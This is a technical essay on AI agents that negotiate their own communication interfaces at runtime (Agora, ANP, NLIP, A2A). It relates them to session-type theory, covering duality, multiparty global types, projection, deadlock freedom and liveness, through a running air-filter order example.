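# Behavioral guarantees for AI agents that negotiate their own interfaces

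## How AI agents agree on an interface while they are running

Programs usually exchange data through an interface, a description of what one program may send another and in what form. Engineers write and publish this description before the programs exchange any messages. A bank's payment service, for example, accepts a request with an account number, an amount and a currency, and answers anything else with an error. Because the description is written in advance, people can reason about it before the programs run. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have developed theory for proving that programs that follow such a description will never receive a message they cannot handle and that their exchange will never get stuck.

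AI agents can do without the advance description. An *agent* is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, to choose its messages and actions on someone's behalf. Two agents from companies that have never heard of each other can agree in English on how to exchange orders or weather forecasts, and begin at once. This saves engineers a good deal of work, but the proofs were about the advance description, and the agents have only an agreement in English prose in its place.

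Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software engineering. An *endpoint* is one party's side of an exchange, whether it is code written by a programmer or a model generating one message at a time. A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the fields and data types a message must have. For example, it might require the price to be a number and the date to be a string in year-month-day order. A *protocol* is the set of rules for who may send which message, and in what order. An agent's *interface* consists of the schemas and protocol that others use to communicate with it. In *runtime negotiation*, the agents agree on the interface themselves while they are running, usually in natural language.

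The literature on agents uses "protocol" more loosely. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines a protocol by the format, sequence and meaning of its messages, and reserves "schema" for the structure of their contents. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) applies "protocol" to any standardized description of structured communication. A list of fields counts as a protocol under that definition, even without a rule about which agent goes first.

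### Safety and liveness

A *behavioral guarantee* is a statement about every possible run of an exchange. A trial in which a pair of agents completed 990 of 1,000 orders is useful, but its result describes only those 1,000 orders.

Theorists classify such guarantees by how they can fail. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, for example that the supplier never ships to an address the buyer did not give. A violation happens at a definite moment, the record up to that moment is enough to prove it, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, for example that the buyer eventually pays for every accepted order. No finite record can prove a violation, because the buyer may still pay later. Businesses avoid this problem by setting deadlines. "The buyer pays within thirty days" is a safety property, because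 on day thirty-one the record shows whether the buyer paid on time.

Safety alone is easy to guarantee, because an agent that never sends anything never sends anything wrong. A useful set of guarantees must therefore also include some assurance of liveness, meaning that the work gets done. *Deadlock freedom* guarantees that the parties never reach a state in which each waits for another and none can move. It is formally a safety property, because it rules out a definite bad state, but people want it for the sake of liveness, since a deadlocked exchange delivers nothing.

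### An order for filters

Suppose a maintenance company needs 100 air filters, and a supplier sells them in boxes of ten. The company's agent and the supplier's agent talk in English until they agree on a text, in which the supplier "quotes 40 for the filters" and the buyer "pays on shipment".

The price of 40 could be per filter, which makes the order cost 4,000, or per box, which makes it cost 400. A schema with a numeric price field does not resolve the ambiguity, since 40 is valid either way. Even if every message has the right form and arrives when the other side expects it, the invoice could be ten times what the buyer meant to spend.

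The payment clause is ambiguous about order. "On shipment" may mean that payment releases the goods, or that dispatch of the goods triggers payment. If both endpoints use the same reading, the exchange works under either one. If each uses the reading that favors its own side, the supplier's endpoint waits for the money, the buyer's waits for the shipping notice, and they deadlock. If each uses the reading that favors the other side, the supplier ships at once, the buyer pays at once, and the deal goes through even though they were following different protocols, so a test of this case would record a success despite the mismatch.

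A formal description of who sends what, and when, resolves the ambiguity about payment, but it resolves the ambiguity about price only if it also states the unit.

"Negotiation" can mean haggling over a deal, such as whether the filters should cost 40 or 38, or settling an interface, such as whether a quote has a field for the unit and which side moves first. *LLM-X* (2026), a design for an exchange where personal agents bargain, provides only for haggling. A gateway checks each message's envelope against a schema, and the agents bargain by filling in ready-made message types: a call for proposals; an offer with a value, a timestamp and conditions; and an acceptance or rejection that refers to an earlier message. An agent could enter 40 as the value and "pays on shipment" as a condition, and the message would pass the check without specifying the unit or which side moves first.

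### Agora, from a question to a routine

The best-known design for negotiating an interface is Agora, which Marro and colleagues, most of them at Oxford University, published in October 2024. It is a *meta-protocol*, a small set of rules for agreeing on other protocols. Its design starts from a trade-off among versatility (the agents can exchange many kinds of message), efficiency (messages take little computation to process) and portability (supporting the protocol takes little human work). Natural language is versatile, but every message requires a call to a model. A conventional programming interface takes little computation to run, but it handles a narrow range of messages and someone has to implement it. Agora therefore uses existing standards for the most common messages, structured data for less common ones and natural language for rare ones.

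In the running example, an agent called Alice manages bookings for guided tours of London and warns customers about heavy rain, while an agent called Bob serves weather forecasts from a database. Alice ran on Llama 3 405B and Bob on GPT-4o, both 2024 models.

One agent asks another, Bob, in English for the weather forecast for London on 27 September 2024. Bob's model turns the question into a database query and writes back that it will be rainy and 11 degrees Celsius, with 12 millimeters of precipitation. The agents don't have to agree on anything beforehand, but every exchange needs one model call to write the question and another to phrase the answer. As the number of questions grows, these calls come to make up most of the cost.

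So Alice looks for a protocol that both sides already support. Agents can publish a list of the protocols they know at a standard address. If none is suitable, the two models negotiate, which takes three messages in the transcript that Marro and colleagues print. Alice states the task and proposes JSON, a common text format that organizes data into named fields, with a date and a location as inputs and three values as outputs. Bob specifies the layout of the date, temperature as a number in degrees Celsius, precipitation in millimeters, and a weather condition that must be sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. Alice accepts. The result is a *protocol document*, a plain-text description of a negotiated protocol, which agents can store, share and refer to.

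Agora has no central registry to name documents, so the agents then identify the document by its *hash*, a short string that a fixed formula (SHA-1, in this case) computes from the text. Changing even a comma changes the hash. From then on, every request has three fields, which hold the hash, a list of places where the receiver can download the document, and the message body in the form the document prescribes. A receiver without the document downloads it, recomputes the hash to check that it has the right text, and keeps a copy. For a message in plain language, the hash field is null.

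At this point, a model may still be reading and writing every message, though in a tidier format. The saving comes from *routines*, short programs that either side can have its model write to handle the fields in the document. That side then runs the program instead of calling the model. Each side decides this for itself, so Bob can answer with a routine while an occasional customer still uses a model to write requests. A third agent that took no part in the negotiation can also use the document. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a later survey of agent protocols, summarizes the scheme as a gradual convergence from unstructured dialogue to fully specified exchanges.

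If the receiver cannot use a protocol, it returns the status "rejected". If a routine breaks on some input, the agents can go back to English and let the models take over. Under Agora's specification, an error that the protocol document provides for counts as a success and carries the document's own error message. Any other error counts as a failure. Bob and Alice's weather document provides for no errors. It has no reply for a date too far ahead to forecast, and no value for fog.

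The hash lets each agent check that it holds the same text as the other, but it doesn't ensure that both will implement the text the same way. Agora leaves that to the models. If the two agents in the filter trade had hashed a document containing "quotes 40 for the filters" and "pays on shipment", each could have referred to it without confusing it with another agreement, but each could still have written a routine based on its own reading of the document.

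### What the 2024 demonstrations measured

Marro and colleagues report that, in the weather example, negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost 0.043 US dollars in model calls, while one exchange in natural language cost an average of 0.020 dollars. The agents therefore recover the initial cost by the third use.

The larger demonstration had 100 agents: 85 assistants with errands to run and 15 servers offering services such as hotel rooms, taxis, restaurant meals and traffic data. They ran on three models and two kinds of database. The researchers told the agents who could contact whom but gave them no schemas. Each assistant counted its exchanges with each server about each kind of task. After three exchanges, it looked for an existing protocol document in the server's list or in one of three shared databases, and after five it opened a negotiation. Servers also requested a negotiation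 after ten natural-language exchanges, counted across all senders. The shared databases periodically passed their documents to one another, so protocols gradually spread across the network.

Running 1,000 queries on the network cost 7.67 dollars. The same number cost 36.23 dollars on a control network that used natural language throughout, nearly five times as much, and the gap was still widening when the run ended. The agents also formed chains of requests that nobody had specified in full. For example, a restaurant's agent called a delivery service, whose agent queried the traffic agent about the roads. Each agent had information only about its immediate neighbors.

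Dollar amounts from 2024 mean little now, and the ratio depends on how often agents repeat the same types of query. The set-up favored repetition because a few assistants sent a large share of the queries, and each assistant drew its queries from at most three types. Sander and colleagues argue instead that negotiating schemas at runtime severely reduces efficiency because it adds so many tokens (the units of text in which providers bill) and so much delay. They offer no measurements, and negotiation accounted for only 6% of the spending in the 100-agent network. But they are surely right about two agents that interact only once.

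The larger gap in the evidence is that Marro and colleagues report each network's cost and number of model calls, but not how many of the 1,000 answers were right. The only failures they count are 8 queries that got no response from Google's Gemini service. A routine that returned a temperature in Fahrenheit in a field meant for Celsius would still have counted as a saving. Some of the tools were also mock-ups, so a taxi agent only simulated sending a taxi.

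The demonstration also did not test the order of messages. Every task was what the paper calls single-round, with one request and one reply, so there was little order to get wrong. In the weather negotiation, Alice began by asking for a format in which the implementation receives a string and returns a string. The price ambiguity in the filter trade could have occurred in this network, but the payment ambiguity requires at least a quote, an order, a payment and a dispatch, with some rule about whether payment or dispatch comes first, and no task in the trial had that sequence of steps.

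### Agora since 2024

Surveys have continued to discuss Agora since its Python library was last updated, which DepScope, a third-party package index, dates to 3 January 2025. DepScope's *agora-protocol* entry also counts two downloads a week. The library is at version 0.2.0, and its *agora-protocol* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still labels it an open beta and warns of breaking changes. In August 2025, *Contemporary Agent Technology*, which compares language-model agents with the older kind, judged proposals like Agora to be "in very early stages" and possibly not widely acceptable. In 2026, Sander and colleagues classed Agora as not production ready.

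Researchers still discuss Agora. In a July 2025 message to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, which Moriondo quotes, Marro argued that the ontology-based languages of earlier agent research, which rely on a formal vocabulary agreed in advance, do not map well to general-purpose agents that work in natural language. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compares how exposed four protocols, including Agora, are to attack. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) still lists Agora in October 2026, but the recommended order of adoption that it relays omits it.

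The benchmark *ProtocolBench* (2025) tested teams of agents using Agora and three rival protocols. In a scenario with a planner, a reader, a summarizer and a judge, Agora averaged 2.33 for quality and 6.27 for success, while A2A, a protocol that began at Google, averaged 2.51 and 9.29. These scores grade the finished task. They do not separately measure whether two agents that negotiate a document then do the same thing with it, which the 2024 demonstrations also left open.

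### Negotiating, then generating and testing code

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is a more ambitious project from an open-source community with Chinese roots. *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (Chang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers. The lowest handles identity and encryption, and the highest handles how agents describe themselves and find one another. The middle layer is a meta-protocol layer that develops Agora's idea into something closer to a software project.

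One agent sends the other a request in natural language. The request describes what the agent needs, what it will supply and what it expects back, and proposes candidate protocols, including the transport and data format. The second agent's model compares the request with that agent's capabilities and accepts, refuses or makes a counter-proposal, for as many rounds as it takes. Once they agree, each agent generates and deploys code for its own end. In a step that Agora lacks, the two agents then negotiate test data and run their new code against each other, and they go live only when the tests pass. If the requirements change, they start again from the beginning.

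Joint testing is a real improvement, but whether it would catch the price ambiguity in the filter trade depends on the test. If the agents ran a test order for 100 filters and compared the totals computed at each end, they would find 4,000 at one end and 400 at the other. A test that checked only whether a quote arrives and the receiving code can read it would pass despite the ambiguity. There is no particular reason to expect the agents to choose the first test, since they failed to notice the ambiguity when they agreed on the interface. Even a well-chosen test covers only the runs that somebody thought to try.

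Chang and colleagues report no measurements, but they say that negotiation takes time and depends on how well the models write code. Negotiating again for every exchange would be enormously expensive and make for a poor experience, so they recommend that agents save the results, reuse them and share them with others. The white paper leaves for future research why an agent would upload its results for strangers and how a population of agents would settle on one version.

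In practice, ANP seems to have moved toward its other layers. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, October 2026), a study of protocol risks, describes agents that look up an identity, read a published description and invoke the interface it specifies. It presents the meta-protocol as optional.

### An envelope and no agreement

On 10 December 2025, Ecma International (2025), which standardizes JavaScript, published five standards and a technical report for the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP). It promoted NLIP as a universal envelope that replaces hard-coded programming interfaces.

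Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), the core standard, requires only three fields in each message: format, subformat and content. The format is one of six values, including text, structured data, binary data and location. The subformat is more specific, such as a particular human language or JSON. A message can carry further parts with the same structure. These may include tokens that the other endpoint must return unchanged, which lets the two endpoints keep track of their conversation. Every conforming endpoint must be able to handle English text. Endpoints can use messages marked "control" to negotiate configuration parameters. The standard leaves the interpretation of all other messages to the receiving endpoint.

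The message "We quote 40 for the filters", marked as English text, thus conforms to NLIP. The buyer's model files 40 under whatever heading its own records have, perhaps price per filter or price per box. In Agora the two sides would at least share a document that a third party could inspect. NLIP standardizes only the message's envelope, so the parties never need to agree on an interface for the content, and each interprets every message afresh.

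Proponents of natural-language communication between agents see its main attraction as letting one agent change how it stores information without requiring changes to the others. *Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication* (Verma, Bertino and colleagues, discussion draft, February 2026) describes an agent that registers with a directory by writing that it is running on a certain host, on port 1430. The directory's model converts the sentence into a web address for its own records. If the directory later changes its records to hold the host, port and protocol separately, agents can keep sending the same sentence. If the messages had a fixed structure, every agent would have needed an update.

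The sentence in this example names a host and a port but no protocol, so the upgraded directory has an empty field, and its model must either request the protocol or infer it. Verma and colleagues recommend that the receiver turn its internal record back into text and return it, so that the sender can check the translation and notice a missing field. For the filters, this would work if the buyer's agent reported what it had stored, such as "I have recorded a price of 40 per filter," but not if it simply repeated that the quote was 40 for the filters. The remedy also checks only data, so the agents can confirm the price accurately and still deadlock over who moves first. The draft states that NLIP added little or no overhead in the team's own tests and often beat conventional interfaces at registration, but it gives no figures.

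### Choosing from a published list

Most agents in use today rely on schemas that developers defined in advance. Sander and colleagues sorted nine open-source protocols by how flexible their schemas are. Two have a single schema. In five, developers define several schemas in advance and the caller chooses among them at runtime; these include A2A and the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools. Only Agora and ANP let agents work out a new schema together. The paper dates from June 2026, but the sample was gathered in July 2025. Protocols needed a working implementation to be included, but not commercial use, so two out of nine, if anything, overstates how common runtime negotiation is.

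The difference between choosing an interface from a published list and negotiating one matters a great deal for guarantees, although both give two programs that have never met a way to communicate. Every option on a published list exists before the run, so engineers have time to examine each one and prove the properties they want, which will then hold whichever option the agents pick. Suppose the supplier offered two order forms, one with a price per filter and payment in advance, and the other with a price per box and payment after dispatch. Neither ambiguity in the filter trade could arise, but a buyer who needed a third arrangement would be unable to order. The description of a negotiated interface is written during the run, so any check on it must also happen during the run, before the first order goes through and with no engineer present.

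Once agents have negotiated and stored a protocol document, however, the next agent to use it is choosing from a list. In the 100-agent network, checking whether existing protocols were suitable accounted for 22% of the spending, compared with 6% for negotiation. Agents in a mature Agora network would presumably spend most of their time selecting from a list that no human had reviewed. *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026), an individual proposal from June 2026, combines selection and negotiation in a single design. Eighteen basic methods are always available, and the agent and server negotiate anything further in one round trip, under rules that include a curated catalog of methods.

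Adoption has favored protocols that define agents' interactions in advance, such as A2A. Turing Post, a technology newsletter, reports that Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, that a stable version 1.0 followed on 12 March 2026, and that more than 150 organizations support it. Organizations can support a protocol without using it, but *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) also mentions live deployments in which agents bargain with real consequences, including PayPal's workflows for merchants. Many agents on A2A therefore negotiate, but they mostly bargain over deals, using messages and task stages that the protocol has already defined.

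Standardization is heading the same way. ANP's community brought a framework to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's basic technical standards. *Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had co-authors from China's three big telephone companies and Huawei, and that version of the draft lapsed in April 2026. On 23 July 2026, engineers met in Vienna to discuss forming a working group on agent communication (IETF, 2026, draft minutes). The slides (IETF, 2026) include a proposal to base the group's requirements on the de facto standards that open-source projects already implement. In most of those standards, by Sander and colleagues' count, agents choose among schemas that people wrote beforehand.

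## What session types state and guarantee

The two agents in the filter trade could deadlock because "pays on shipment" does not specify who moves first. A *session type* is a formal type that states the order, direction and content type of the messages on a channel, so it settles who moves first. Compilers have long used types to check that a program never adds a price to a street address. With session types, they can also check that a program never waits for a message when it should send one.

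Honda introduced the idea for two-party conversations in *Types for Dyadic Interaction* (1993). These types covered sending, receiving, sequencing and two kinds of choice, and each had a *co-type* for the other side of the conversation. In *Language Primitives and Type Discipline for Structured Communication-Based Programming* (1998), Honda, Vasconcelos and Kubo added loops and a way to hand a conversation over to another program partway through. Programming languages of the time had constructs only for a single message or procedure call, so programmers had to write a long conversation as a string of unrelated exchanges. The 1998 paper compares this to building whole programs from assignments and jumps, as in early Fortran. It. instead groups a series of interactions between two parties into a *session* and gives the whole series one type.

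### The grammar

Vasconcelos and Yoshida (2006) restated the 1998 system in a technical report with the same title. Leaving out the forms for handing over a conversation, their grammar comes to this:

```
T ::=  !S; T
    |  ?S; T
    |  ⊕{l1: T1, ..., ln: Tn}
    |  &{l1: T1, ..., ln: Tn}
    |  μt. T
    |  t
    |  end
```

S is a type of data, such as a whole number, and l1 to ln are labels, which are short fixed words like "accept".

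| Construct | Name | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| `!S; T` | send | Send a value of type S, then continue as T. |
| `?S; T` | receive | Wait for a value of type S, then continue as T. |
| `⊕{...}` | internal choice | Pick one of these labels, send it, and continue with the type beside it. |
| `&{...}` | external choice | Wait for the other side to send one of these labels, and continue with the type beside it. |
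| `μt. T` | recursion | Call this point t, then do T. |
| `t` | recursion variable | Go back to the point called t. |
| `end` | end | Stop. |

The filter trade, with payment before dispatch, becomes a pair of types:

```
Buyer    =  !int; ?money; ⊕{accept: !money; ?date; end,  decline: end}
Supplier =  ?int; !money; &{accept: ?money; !date; end,  decline: end}
```

The buyer sends the number of filters, waits for a price, and then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it sends the money and waits for the date of dispatch. The supplier does the reverse at every step. To let the buyer haggle, a designer would put `μt.` in front of `?money` and add a third label, `counter: !money; t`, which lets the buyer name its own price and go back to waiting for a new quote.

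### Duality and the payment deadlock

Two endpoints fit together when their types are *dual*, meaning that each is the other with sending and receiving swapped, and internal and external choice swapped:

```
dual(!S; T)      =  ?S; dual(T)
dual(?S; T)      =  !S; dual(T)
dual(⊕{li: Ti})  =  &{li: dual(Ti)}
dual(&{li: Ti})  =  ⊕{li: dual(Ti)}
dual(μt. T)      =  μt. dual(T)
dual(t)          =  t
dual(end)        =  end
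```

The buyer and supplier above pass this test. Now suppose that each side reads "pays on shipment" in its own favor:

```
Buyer    =  !int; ?money; ⊕{accept: ?date; !money; end,  decline: end}
Supplier =  ?int; !money; &{accept: ?money; !date; end,  decline: end}
```

The dual of the buyer's accept branch is `!date; ?money; end`, but the supplier has `?money; !date; end`. When the programs run, the quantity, the price and the word "accept" all arrive. Then the buyer waits for the date while the supplier waits for the money, and neither ever sends. A few test runs could easily miss the fault, because every trade that the buyer declines would finish normally, but comparing the two types symbol by symbol finds it before the first order.

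Either company can correct the pair. The buyer can switch to `!money; ?date; end`, which restores payment in advance, or the supplier can switch to `!date; ?money; end` and ship first. Both corrected pairs are dual. The choice between them is a commercial question about who bears the risk, which the theory does not address.

If each side instead reads the clause in the other's favor, the buyer has `!money; ?date; end` and the supplier has `!date; ?money; end`. These types are not dual either, but whether the trade completes depends on the channel. If a sender must wait until the receiver takes the message, the trade deadlocks. If the channel stores messages in a queue, both sides can send and then receive, and the trade completes. McDermott and Yoshida (2026) observe in *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* that queues remove some deadlocks in this way. Duality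 is therefore stricter than necessary for queued messages, and a looser relation, asynchronous subtyping, accepts such pairs.

Duality does not determine whether the quote is per filter or per box, since both have type `money`. A designer could put the unit into the type by having the supplier choose the label `perFilter` or `perBox` before sending the number. The buyer's program would then need separate code for each label. The check would confirm that this code exists, but not that it multiplies by the right quantity.

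### From a type to every run

Duality compares two descriptions, so to conclude anything about the programs, someone must also check that each program has the type its description gives it. A type checker does this without running the code. If the type is `!int; T`, the program's next communication must send a whole number, and the rest of the program must have type T. If the type is an external choice, the program needs code for every label. If it is an internal choice, the program can pick any label on the list. Both arms of an if-statement must fit the same type.

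For programs that pass type checking, Vasconcelos and Yoshida proved a theorem they call type safety: "A typable program never reduces into an error." An error here is a state in which two programs attempt mismatched actions on the same channel, such as two receives, or three or more programs use the channel at once.

The proof covers every run because of an intermediate result called *subject reduction*. If a well-typed program takes one step, the program that remains is also well typed. No well-typed program is in an error state, so a run of any length that starts well typed never reaches an error. Type-checking the code once therefore covers infinitely many possible conversations.

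Vasconcelos and Yoshida wrote out the full proofs because researchers had discovered that some systems published after 1998 did not satisfy the theorem. Those systems had a more liberal rule for handing over conversations, under which a program that held one end of a channel could also receive the other end and then wait for a message that only it could send. The original 1998 system did not have this flaw.

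The theorem also applies to each channel separately, so a deadlock can still occur between sessions. Suppose the buyer and the supplier have two orders open, each in its own session. The buyer's program waits for the dispatch date of order A before it pays for order B. The supplier's program waits for the payment for order B before it sends the date for order A. Both sessions are stuck, even though the types within each one are dual. Researchers have built type systems that prevent this by ordering events across sessions, but the usual guarantee of deadlock freedom applies to programs that take part in a single session.

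### Three parties and a global type

Suppose the supplier now hires a carrier, who sends the dispatch notice directly to the buyer. The buyer waits for that notice before paying, the supplier waits for the money before giving the carrier the delivery address, and the carrier waits for the address before sending the notice. The three parties deadlock even though each pair has dual types, with one party expecting each message the other sends.

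Honda, Yoshida and Carbone addressed this problem in *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (2008; journal version 2016). In their example, two buyers pool their money to buy an expensive book from a seller. They argue that splitting this conversation into three two-party sessions loses essential information about the order of messages. In a two-party session, either side's type determines the whole conversation because the other side's type is its dual, but no single party's type is enough when there are three.

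They therefore start from a *global type*, which describes the entire exchange from the outside. Without the channel numbers in their notation, the grammar is:

```
G ::=  p → q : ⟨U⟩. G
    |  p → q : {l1: G1, ..., ln: Gn}
    |  G, G'
    |  μt. G
    |  t
    |  end
```

Besides loops and endings, which work as before, an exchange can take three forms. In the first, p sends q a value of type U and the exchange continues as G. In the second, p picks a label and sends it to q, and the exchange continues with the type beside that label. In the third, two exchanges run side by side. This grammar cannot express the circular wait, because any exchange that contains messages must begin with one that some party is free to send.

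*Projection* derives each party's part, called a *local type*, from the global type. For a message from p to q, p's local type has a send, q's has a receive, and every other party's omits the message. Choices work the same way for the two parties involved. They are harder to project onto other parties, which have to behave correctly without having seen the label.

Here is a natural first attempt at the three-party trade:

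```
Buyer → Supplier : ⟨int⟩.
Supplier → Buyer : ⟨money⟩.
Buyer → Supplier : {
  accept:   Buyer → Supplier : ⟨money⟩.
            Supplier → Carrier : ⟨address⟩.
            Carrier → Buyer : ⟨date⟩. end,
  decline:  end }
```

Projection onto the buyer and the supplier is straightforward. The buyer sends the quantity, receives the price, and chooses whether to accept. If it accepts, it sends the money and then receives the date. Its projection omits the message between supplier and carrier.

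The carrier takes no part in the first three messages, so its type depends on the two branches. In the accept branch, it receives an address from the supplier and sends a date to the buyer. In the decline branch, it does nothing. It is never told which branch the buyer took, so if the buyer declines, the carrier waits for an address that will not come. No local type for the carrier is right in both cases, so projection fails.

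One extra message repairs the protocol. The supplier tells the carrier what happened:

```
  accept:   Buyer → Supplier : ⟨money⟩.
            Supplier → Carrier : {collect:
              Supplier → Carrier : ⟨address⟩.
              Carrier → Buyer : ⟨date⟩. end},
  decline:  Supplier → Carrier : {cancel: end} }
```

The three local types are now as follows, with each action naming the other party:

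```
Buyer    =  Supplier!int; Supplier?money;
            Supplier⊕{accept: Supplier!money; Carrier?date; end,
                      decline: end}

Supplier =  Buyer?int; Buyer!money;
            Buyer&{accept: Buyer?money;
                           Carrier⊕{collect: Carrier!address; end},
                   decline: Carrier⊕{cancel: end}}

Carrier  =  Supplier&{collect: Supplier?address; Buyer!date; end,
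                      cancel: end}
```

Even this version fails under the original 2008 rule, now called *plain merging*, because the carrier acts differently after "collect" and "cancel". Plain merging requires a party outside a choice to behave identically in every branch. A later rule, *full merging*, accepts the protocol. If the party starts every branch by receiving from the same sender, full merging combines the branches into one external choice with all their labels. If two branches share a label, what follows it must merge too. Two sends merge only if they offer the same labels, because a party about to send has no incoming message from which to identify the branch. An `end` merges only with another `end`, so the first attempt also fails under full merging.

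Honda, Yoshida and Carbone give a smaller example of the same fault. A tells B either "ok" or "quit". C then sends D a truth value in the first case and a number in the second, though neither C nor D has heard from A. They fix this by having C send a truth value in both cases. In the filter trade, the same fix would make the carrier drive out even when nothing had been sold, so it is better to tell the carrier whether there was a sale.

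They also require a property called linearity, which prevents messages that share a channel from being confused. In the book example, the second buyer receives two whole numbers, the price from the seller and the contribution from the first buyer, and they can arrive in either order. If both used one channel, the second buyer could mistake the contribution for the price, and a check of the numbers' types would not catch the error. Linearity rules this out, so the protocol gives the second buyer a separate channel for each number. An algorithm can check linearity, and whether all the projections exist, in time that grows with the square of the protocol's size. A fast check is especially valuable when agents negotiate an interface while running.

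### What the theorems prove

Masters and Yoshida (2027), in *What Is a Good Projection?*, give the most general recent statement of the guarantees. They call a projection method *good* if it meets five conditions. Roughly, these ensure that the local types can take exactly the steps the global type G allows, that the remaining exchange still has a projection after every step, and that a party with no role does nothing. If M is a set of programs running together, ⊢ M : G means that each program type-checks against its projection of G. For any good projection, three results follow from ⊢ M : G.

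The programs M stay within the protocol G, meaning that if M can run to a later state M′, then G can run to some G′ with ⊢ M′ : G′. Conversely, if G can take a step, then M can advance to a state that follows what is left of G. The paper uses the name *session fidelity* only for this second result. *Sound and Complete Characterisations of Liveness by Multiparty Global Protocols* (Pischke and Yoshida, 2026) uses it in the simpler and more common sense that every program adheres to the declared protocol.

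The third result is that M is communication-safe and free of deadlock. Communication safety means that no party receives a message of a kind it does not expect. Deadlock freedom means that in every state M can reach, either M can take another step or every party has finished.

With three parties, deadlock freedom does not guarantee that every party makes progress. If two of them exchange messages forever while a third waits, there is no deadlock, because one of the two can always act. Suppose the buyer in the three-party trade may make any number of counter-offers, and the carrier receives "collect" or "cancel" only when the haggling stops. The carrier might wait forever. Masters and Yoshida give a simpler version of this case, in which one party keeps sending "go" to another, and a third receives nothing until the first cancels.

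*Liveness*, in this literature, means that any party ready to send or receive eventually does so. It assumes fair scheduling, so that two parties who stay ready to communicate are not passed over forever. Fairness does not help the carrier, because the buyer and the supplier keep communicating and never choose the branch that ends the loop. Masters and Yoshida prove that liveness holds if the global type is *balanced*, meaning that at every point in the exchange, each party still involved will take part within a bounded number of steps, whichever branches the others choose. The haggling protocol is not balanced, but it becomes so if the designer allows at most three counter-offers or has the supplier update the carrier in every round. Checking for balance takes time proportional to the size of the type times the number of parties.

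A live exchange can go on forever. The two-party version of the haggling is live because each side always gets the next message it is waiting for, but a filter may never change hands.

### The reach of projection in 2026

Full merging spread because it accepts many more protocols than plain merging, but the older soundness proofs did not cover all of them, as Scalas and Yoshida discovered. *A Synthetic Reconstruction of Multiparty Session Types* (Castro-Perez, Ferreira and Jongmans, 2025) illustrates the problem with a protocol in which Alice, Bob and Carol pass a number around a ring. Alice chooses whether Carol will send back the result at once or wait until Alice asks for it, and Carol learns which from the label on her incoming message. Plain merging rejects this protocol, while full merging accepts it. The protocol is sound, but the older proofs did not establish this because they relied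 on consistency, a many-party version of duality that the ring's projected types do not satisfy.

Researchers have since closed the gap in several ways. Scalas and Yoshida dropped the global type and checked the local types together by exploring their reachable joint states. This handles difficult protocols, but the number of joint states can grow exponentially. Castro-Perez and colleagues instead dropped the local types and checked each program directly against the global type, one at a time. Their method handles all four hard protocols that Scalas and Yoshida set as a benchmark. They also formalized every theorem in Agda, a language in which a computer checks proofs, which is valuable because this field has a record of flawed proofs.

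Masters and Yoshida kept projection and replaced the proof. They show that eight standard projection methods are good, including those with full merging, provided that those that unroll loops as they go accept only suitable global types. Four other published methods are wrong, because a set of programs can pass the type check, take one step, and reach a state that no longer follows any continuation of the protocol. Switching to full merging repairs all four. The choice among the good methods affects speed and liveness. Methods that work through the text of the global type accept only balanced types, so they also guarantee liveness. Methods that unroll loops accept more types, including the endless haggling, but guarantee only safety and deadlock freedom. The most permissive method is too slow for large protocols, though a faster one, combined with subtyping, accepts the same programs.

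Pischke and Yoshida proved that, for messages in which sender and receiver act together, checking programs against a global type accepts exactly the same live programs as checking the local types jointly. Many researchers had believed that starting from a global type must exclude some good programs. The result holds if the checker uses the most precise subtyping, the global type is balanced, and the projection is the most permissive one. The proof includes an algorithm that constructs a global type from any safe and live set of local types. Two companies that each arrive with a description of their own side could thus obtain a shared protocol for people to read, if their descriptions are compatible. Deciding whether they are compatible is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means exponential time in the worst case, and for queued messages no algorithm can decide it in general.

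### Assumptions and omissions

All of these theorems assume that every endpoint has passed the type check. If the supplier's program has not, the theorems guarantee nothing about the exchange, even if the buyer's program behaves well. The checker also needs code to examine, and an endpoint has none if a language model composes each message as it goes.

The channels must be reliable. In the queued version of the theory, each message must arrive exactly once, unaltered, and in order relative to other messages from the same sender on the same channel. Programs must also not compute forever without communicating, so McDermott and Yoshida require every loop to contain a send or a receive.

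Within these limits, the guarantee covers the form and order of messages, but not whether they are true. If a supplier sends a dispatch date for filters that are still in its warehouse, it has sent a value of type `date`, as its type requires. Similarly, a wrong address sent to a carrier still has type `address`.

The guarantee also does not cover whether a program makes good choices. In the book example by Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, the second buyer agrees to the purchase if its share is 99 or less. The program contains that limit, but the session type records only that the buyer will send "ok" or "quit". A buyer with a limit of 99,000 has the same type. A buyer that always quits also has this type, because a program may use only some of the labels its type allows, and it is still safe, live and free of deadlock.

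The theory usually doesn't cover crashes either. In the standard models, a program can send, receive, compute and finish, but no rule lets it stop partway through. A designer can add a label for failure, as Pischke and Yoshida do in an example where a manager is ready to receive the label "crash" from one of its helpers. But a label is a message, so the helper must still be running to send it. Under the standard theorems, if the supplier's server loses power just after taking the buyer's money, the buyer's program will wait indefinitely for the dispatch date, as its type prescribes. Some extensions of the theory do model parties that stop without warning.

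## Testing whether two protocols fit, and changing one during a conversation

Two agents that meet for the first time will rarely bring protocols that mirror each other exactly. Suppose the supplier in the filter trade has added an option since the buyer's company wrote its own side. Customers can now ask the supplier to hold the goods until a date they name:

```
Buyer    =  !int; ?money; ⊕{accept: !money; ?date; end,  decline: end}
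Supplier =  ?int; !money; &{accept: ?money; !date; end,  decline: end,
                            reserve: ?date; end}
```

These types are not dual, because the buyer has no `reserve`. The trade still works, because the supplier doesn't need to receive that label. *Session subtyping* distinguishes harmless differences like this one from harmful ones. Most later work on two-party sessions builds on the form Gay and Hole (2005) gave it in *Subtyping for session types in the pi calculus*.

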